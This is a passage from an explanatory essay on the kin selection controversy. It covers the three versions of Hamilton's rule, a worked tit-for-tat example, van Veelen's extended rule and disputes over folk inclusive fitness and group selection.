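The dispute over insects later narrowed. In *Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality*, Liao, Rong and Queller (2015) re-examined the model and rejected its main new conclusions, including the claim that relatedness was not a cause of eusociality. Nowak and Allen (2015) replied in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that their critics had distorted the original argument. According to Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?*, Nowak and Allen now claimed only that when relatedness is high and constant, other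 factors determine which species become eusocial. Queller and colleagues pointed out that this follows from Hamilton's rule, because if r is the same everywhere, only differences in b and c can make the outcomes differ.

### Three meanings of cost and benefit

One side said that Hamilton's rule almost never holds, and the other said that it always does. In *Hamilton's Rule and its Discontents*, Birch (2013) argues that they were talking about different rules. Birch and Okasha later distinguished three versions of the rule.

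| Version | Meaning of b and c | When it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Special | Payoffs in a particular game | When the effects of individuals' actions simply add up |
| General | Slopes of a regression fitted to the whole population | Always |
| Approximate | Effects of a very small change in behaviour | When selection is weak and genes' effects add up |

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson were right about the special version of Hamilton's rule, and Gardner, West and Wild were right about the general version. Neither group's claim was about the approximate version, which kin selection theorists use most often.

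Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, apply the approximate version to animals that may leave the group they were born in. An animal that leaves dies with probability μ before it can join another group, but it also frees a place at home that its relatives compete for. When hardly any animals leave, selection favours a slightly greater tendency to leave if relatedness within the group exceeds μ. The benefit is smaller when many leave, because fewer relatives remain to take the free places. The approximate version can still give the direction of selection even though the payoffs are not fixed.

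### An example with payoffs that do not add up

Tit for tat (TFT) against ALLD provides a simple test of the other two versions. With b = 3, c = 1 and a continuation probability of 0.5, two TFT players have an expected payoff of 4 each, and the other pairings give the same payoffs as a single encounter. If payoffs were additive, the two TFT players would get 3 − 1 = 2 each. They get 2 more because each keeps helping only if the other does.

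If r is 0.1, a tenth of each player's games are with its own type and the rest are with random members of the population. The special version gives 0.1 × 3 − 1 = −0.7, so it predicts that TFT always declines. In fact, TFT spreads once its share exceeds about 28%. The table compares this prediction with that of the general version.

| Share of TFT | rb − c, special version | Regression b | Regression c | rb − c, general version | TFT's actual advantage |
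|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.70 | 3.35 | 0.65 | −0.32 | −0.32 |
| 50% | −0.70 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 90% | −0.70 | 4.65 | −0.65 | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The general version can't fail, because of the way it defines b and c. It starts by fitting a straight-line equation to everyone's fitness,

fitness = α − cp + bq + ε,

where α is a baseline and ε is the part of an individual's fitness that the equation does not explain. The method of least squares makes ε uncorrelated with p. Therefore

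Cov(fitness, p) = −c Var(p) + b Cov(p, q) = (rb − c) Var(p).

By Price's equation, the gene spreads whenever rb − c is positive. This holds however complicated the payoffs are, because complications only change the fitted values of b and c.

### What does a rule that cannot fail predict?

Nowak and his co-authors objected that b and c no longer describe the behaviour itself. In the example, the game's payoffs are the same in every row, but the regression cost falls from 0.65 to −0.65 as TFT becomes more common. Someone who measured b, c and r when TFT was rare would wrongly conclude that it could never spread.

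Birch shows that even an increase in relatedness can make a cooperative action decline. Suppose an action benefits the actor by 2 and its partner by 4, but each also loses 8 if both perform it. When 10% of the population performs the action, it spreads if r is 0.25 but declines if r is 0.5, because its performers then meet each other too often. The general version of Hamilton's rule gives the correct direction in both cases, but only if b and c are recalculated when r changes.

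Birch nevertheless defends the general version as a way of showing what very different cases have in common. It separates the effect of an individual's own genes from the effect of its partners' genes. This separation can represent real causes if it is fair to divide a joint gain equally between the two partners who produced it. But a regression does not always measure causes, so the equation alone cannot show that the separation is causal.

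### Van Veelen's alternative

In *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, van Veelen (2025) argues that the fact that a rule is always correct is not a good reason to prefer it over another. A still simpler rule predicts fitness from an individual's own gene alone and states that the gene spreads if its carriers have higher fitness. This rule is also always correct, but nobody uses it to explain altruism, because it does not separate the cost of helping from the help that carriers receive. Van Veelen argues that, for the same reason, biologists should not use a rule with only b and c when the effect of one individual's action depends on what the other does.

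Van Veelen therefore adds a term for each such effect. With one interaction term, the result is a rule that David Queller proposed in 1985:

rb + sd > c,

where d is the extra payoff when two cooperators meet and s is the share of cooperators among a cooperator's partners. In the TFT example, b is 3, d is 2 and c is 1, whatever the mixture. Only s changes, from 19% when a tenth of the population plays TFT to 91% when nine-tenths do. The rule separates the payoffs of the game from the state of the population, and it gives the correct threshold of 28%. More complicated interactions require more terms.

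If b and c instead measure the effects of one individual changing its behaviour, Hamilton's rule can fail, as van Veelen (2018) notes in *Can Hamilton's rule be violated?*. Suppose a quarter of the population plays TFT, with r still at 0.1. A TFT player that switched to ALLD would gain 0.35 on average, and its partner would lose 3.65. Since 0.1 × 3.65 is more than 0.35, the rule predicts that TFT will spread, but TFT players average 0.05 less than defectors. The calculation counts the full joint gain of two TFT players twice, once as an effect on the actor and once as an effect on its relative.

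The referees of van Veelen's 2025 article disagreed about its value. One objected that Hamilton's rule was already exact and did not need extending. Van Veelen replied that the article had said so repeatedly, and that its new generality came from the choice of equations to fit. Another referee largely agreed with the argument but pointed out that defenders of the regression version say they are describing a population, not estimating a relationship that will hold elsewhere. A third hoped the article would help reconcile the two sides but doubted field biologists could measure so many extra effects. They seldom measure even b and c, and more often compare behaviour at different levels of relatedness.

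In *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, the mathematician Allen (2025), who had earlier worked with Nowak, thinks that the extra terms describe cooperation more informatively. But Allen points out that neither regression method predicts the outcome of selection, because a biologist can fit the equation only after learning how many offspring everyone had. This is a fair objection to drawing conclusions from one generation of data. In a known game, however, b, c and d stay the same, so van Veelen's rule can predict the outcome in a different mixture. The special rule cannot do this when payoffs interact, and the regression version can do it only by recalculating b and c.

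Van Veelen also concludes that biologists should stop testing the regression version of Hamilton's rule, since no observation could contradict it, and instead find out how the actions of different individuals combine to affect fitness.

### Facts, methods and words

Some of these disagreements are about facts that researchers can investigate, such as how much relatedness and ecological conditions each contributed to the origin of eusociality, and whether the effects of helping are additive in a particular species. Birch reports that non-additive effects are widespread in insect societies and microbial colonies, so the special version often fails in nature as well as in models.

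The choice between kin selection and group selection calculations is mostly about method. West and colleagues argued in 2008 that kin selection methods were easier to apply to particular species and to test. Birch and Okasha reply that biologists have put more work into those methods, so their ease of use does not prove that group selection methods are inherently worse. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, recommend using both, because kin selection studies usually look for the behaviour that selection will eventually produce, while group selection studies follow the process of selection.

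The newest dispute is about how to count offspring. Lutz Fromhage and colleagues have proposed "folk inclusive fitness", which credits individuals with the effects of help they receive as well as help they give. Wild and West object that this can count the same offspring twice. For example, if a helper later receives help from a relative, the resulting offspring would count for both of them, which would make helping look more advantageous than it is. The dispute is substantive because miscounting offspring leads to wrong predictions.

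Whether network and group selection count as kin selection depends largely on how the term is defined. They do if it covers every genetic association between helpers and recipients, but not if it covers only help between family members. Cultural evolution makes the definition harder to settle, because people who copy each other's behaviour can become similar without sharing genes for it.

Whichever definition biologists choose, they cannot add the benefits of kinship and group structure together as if they were independent. If siblings live in the same groups, their relatedness already accounts for some of the differences between groups. In the groups of five, relatedness gave helpers an advantage of rb, and adding the effect of selection between groups would count part of that advantage twice.
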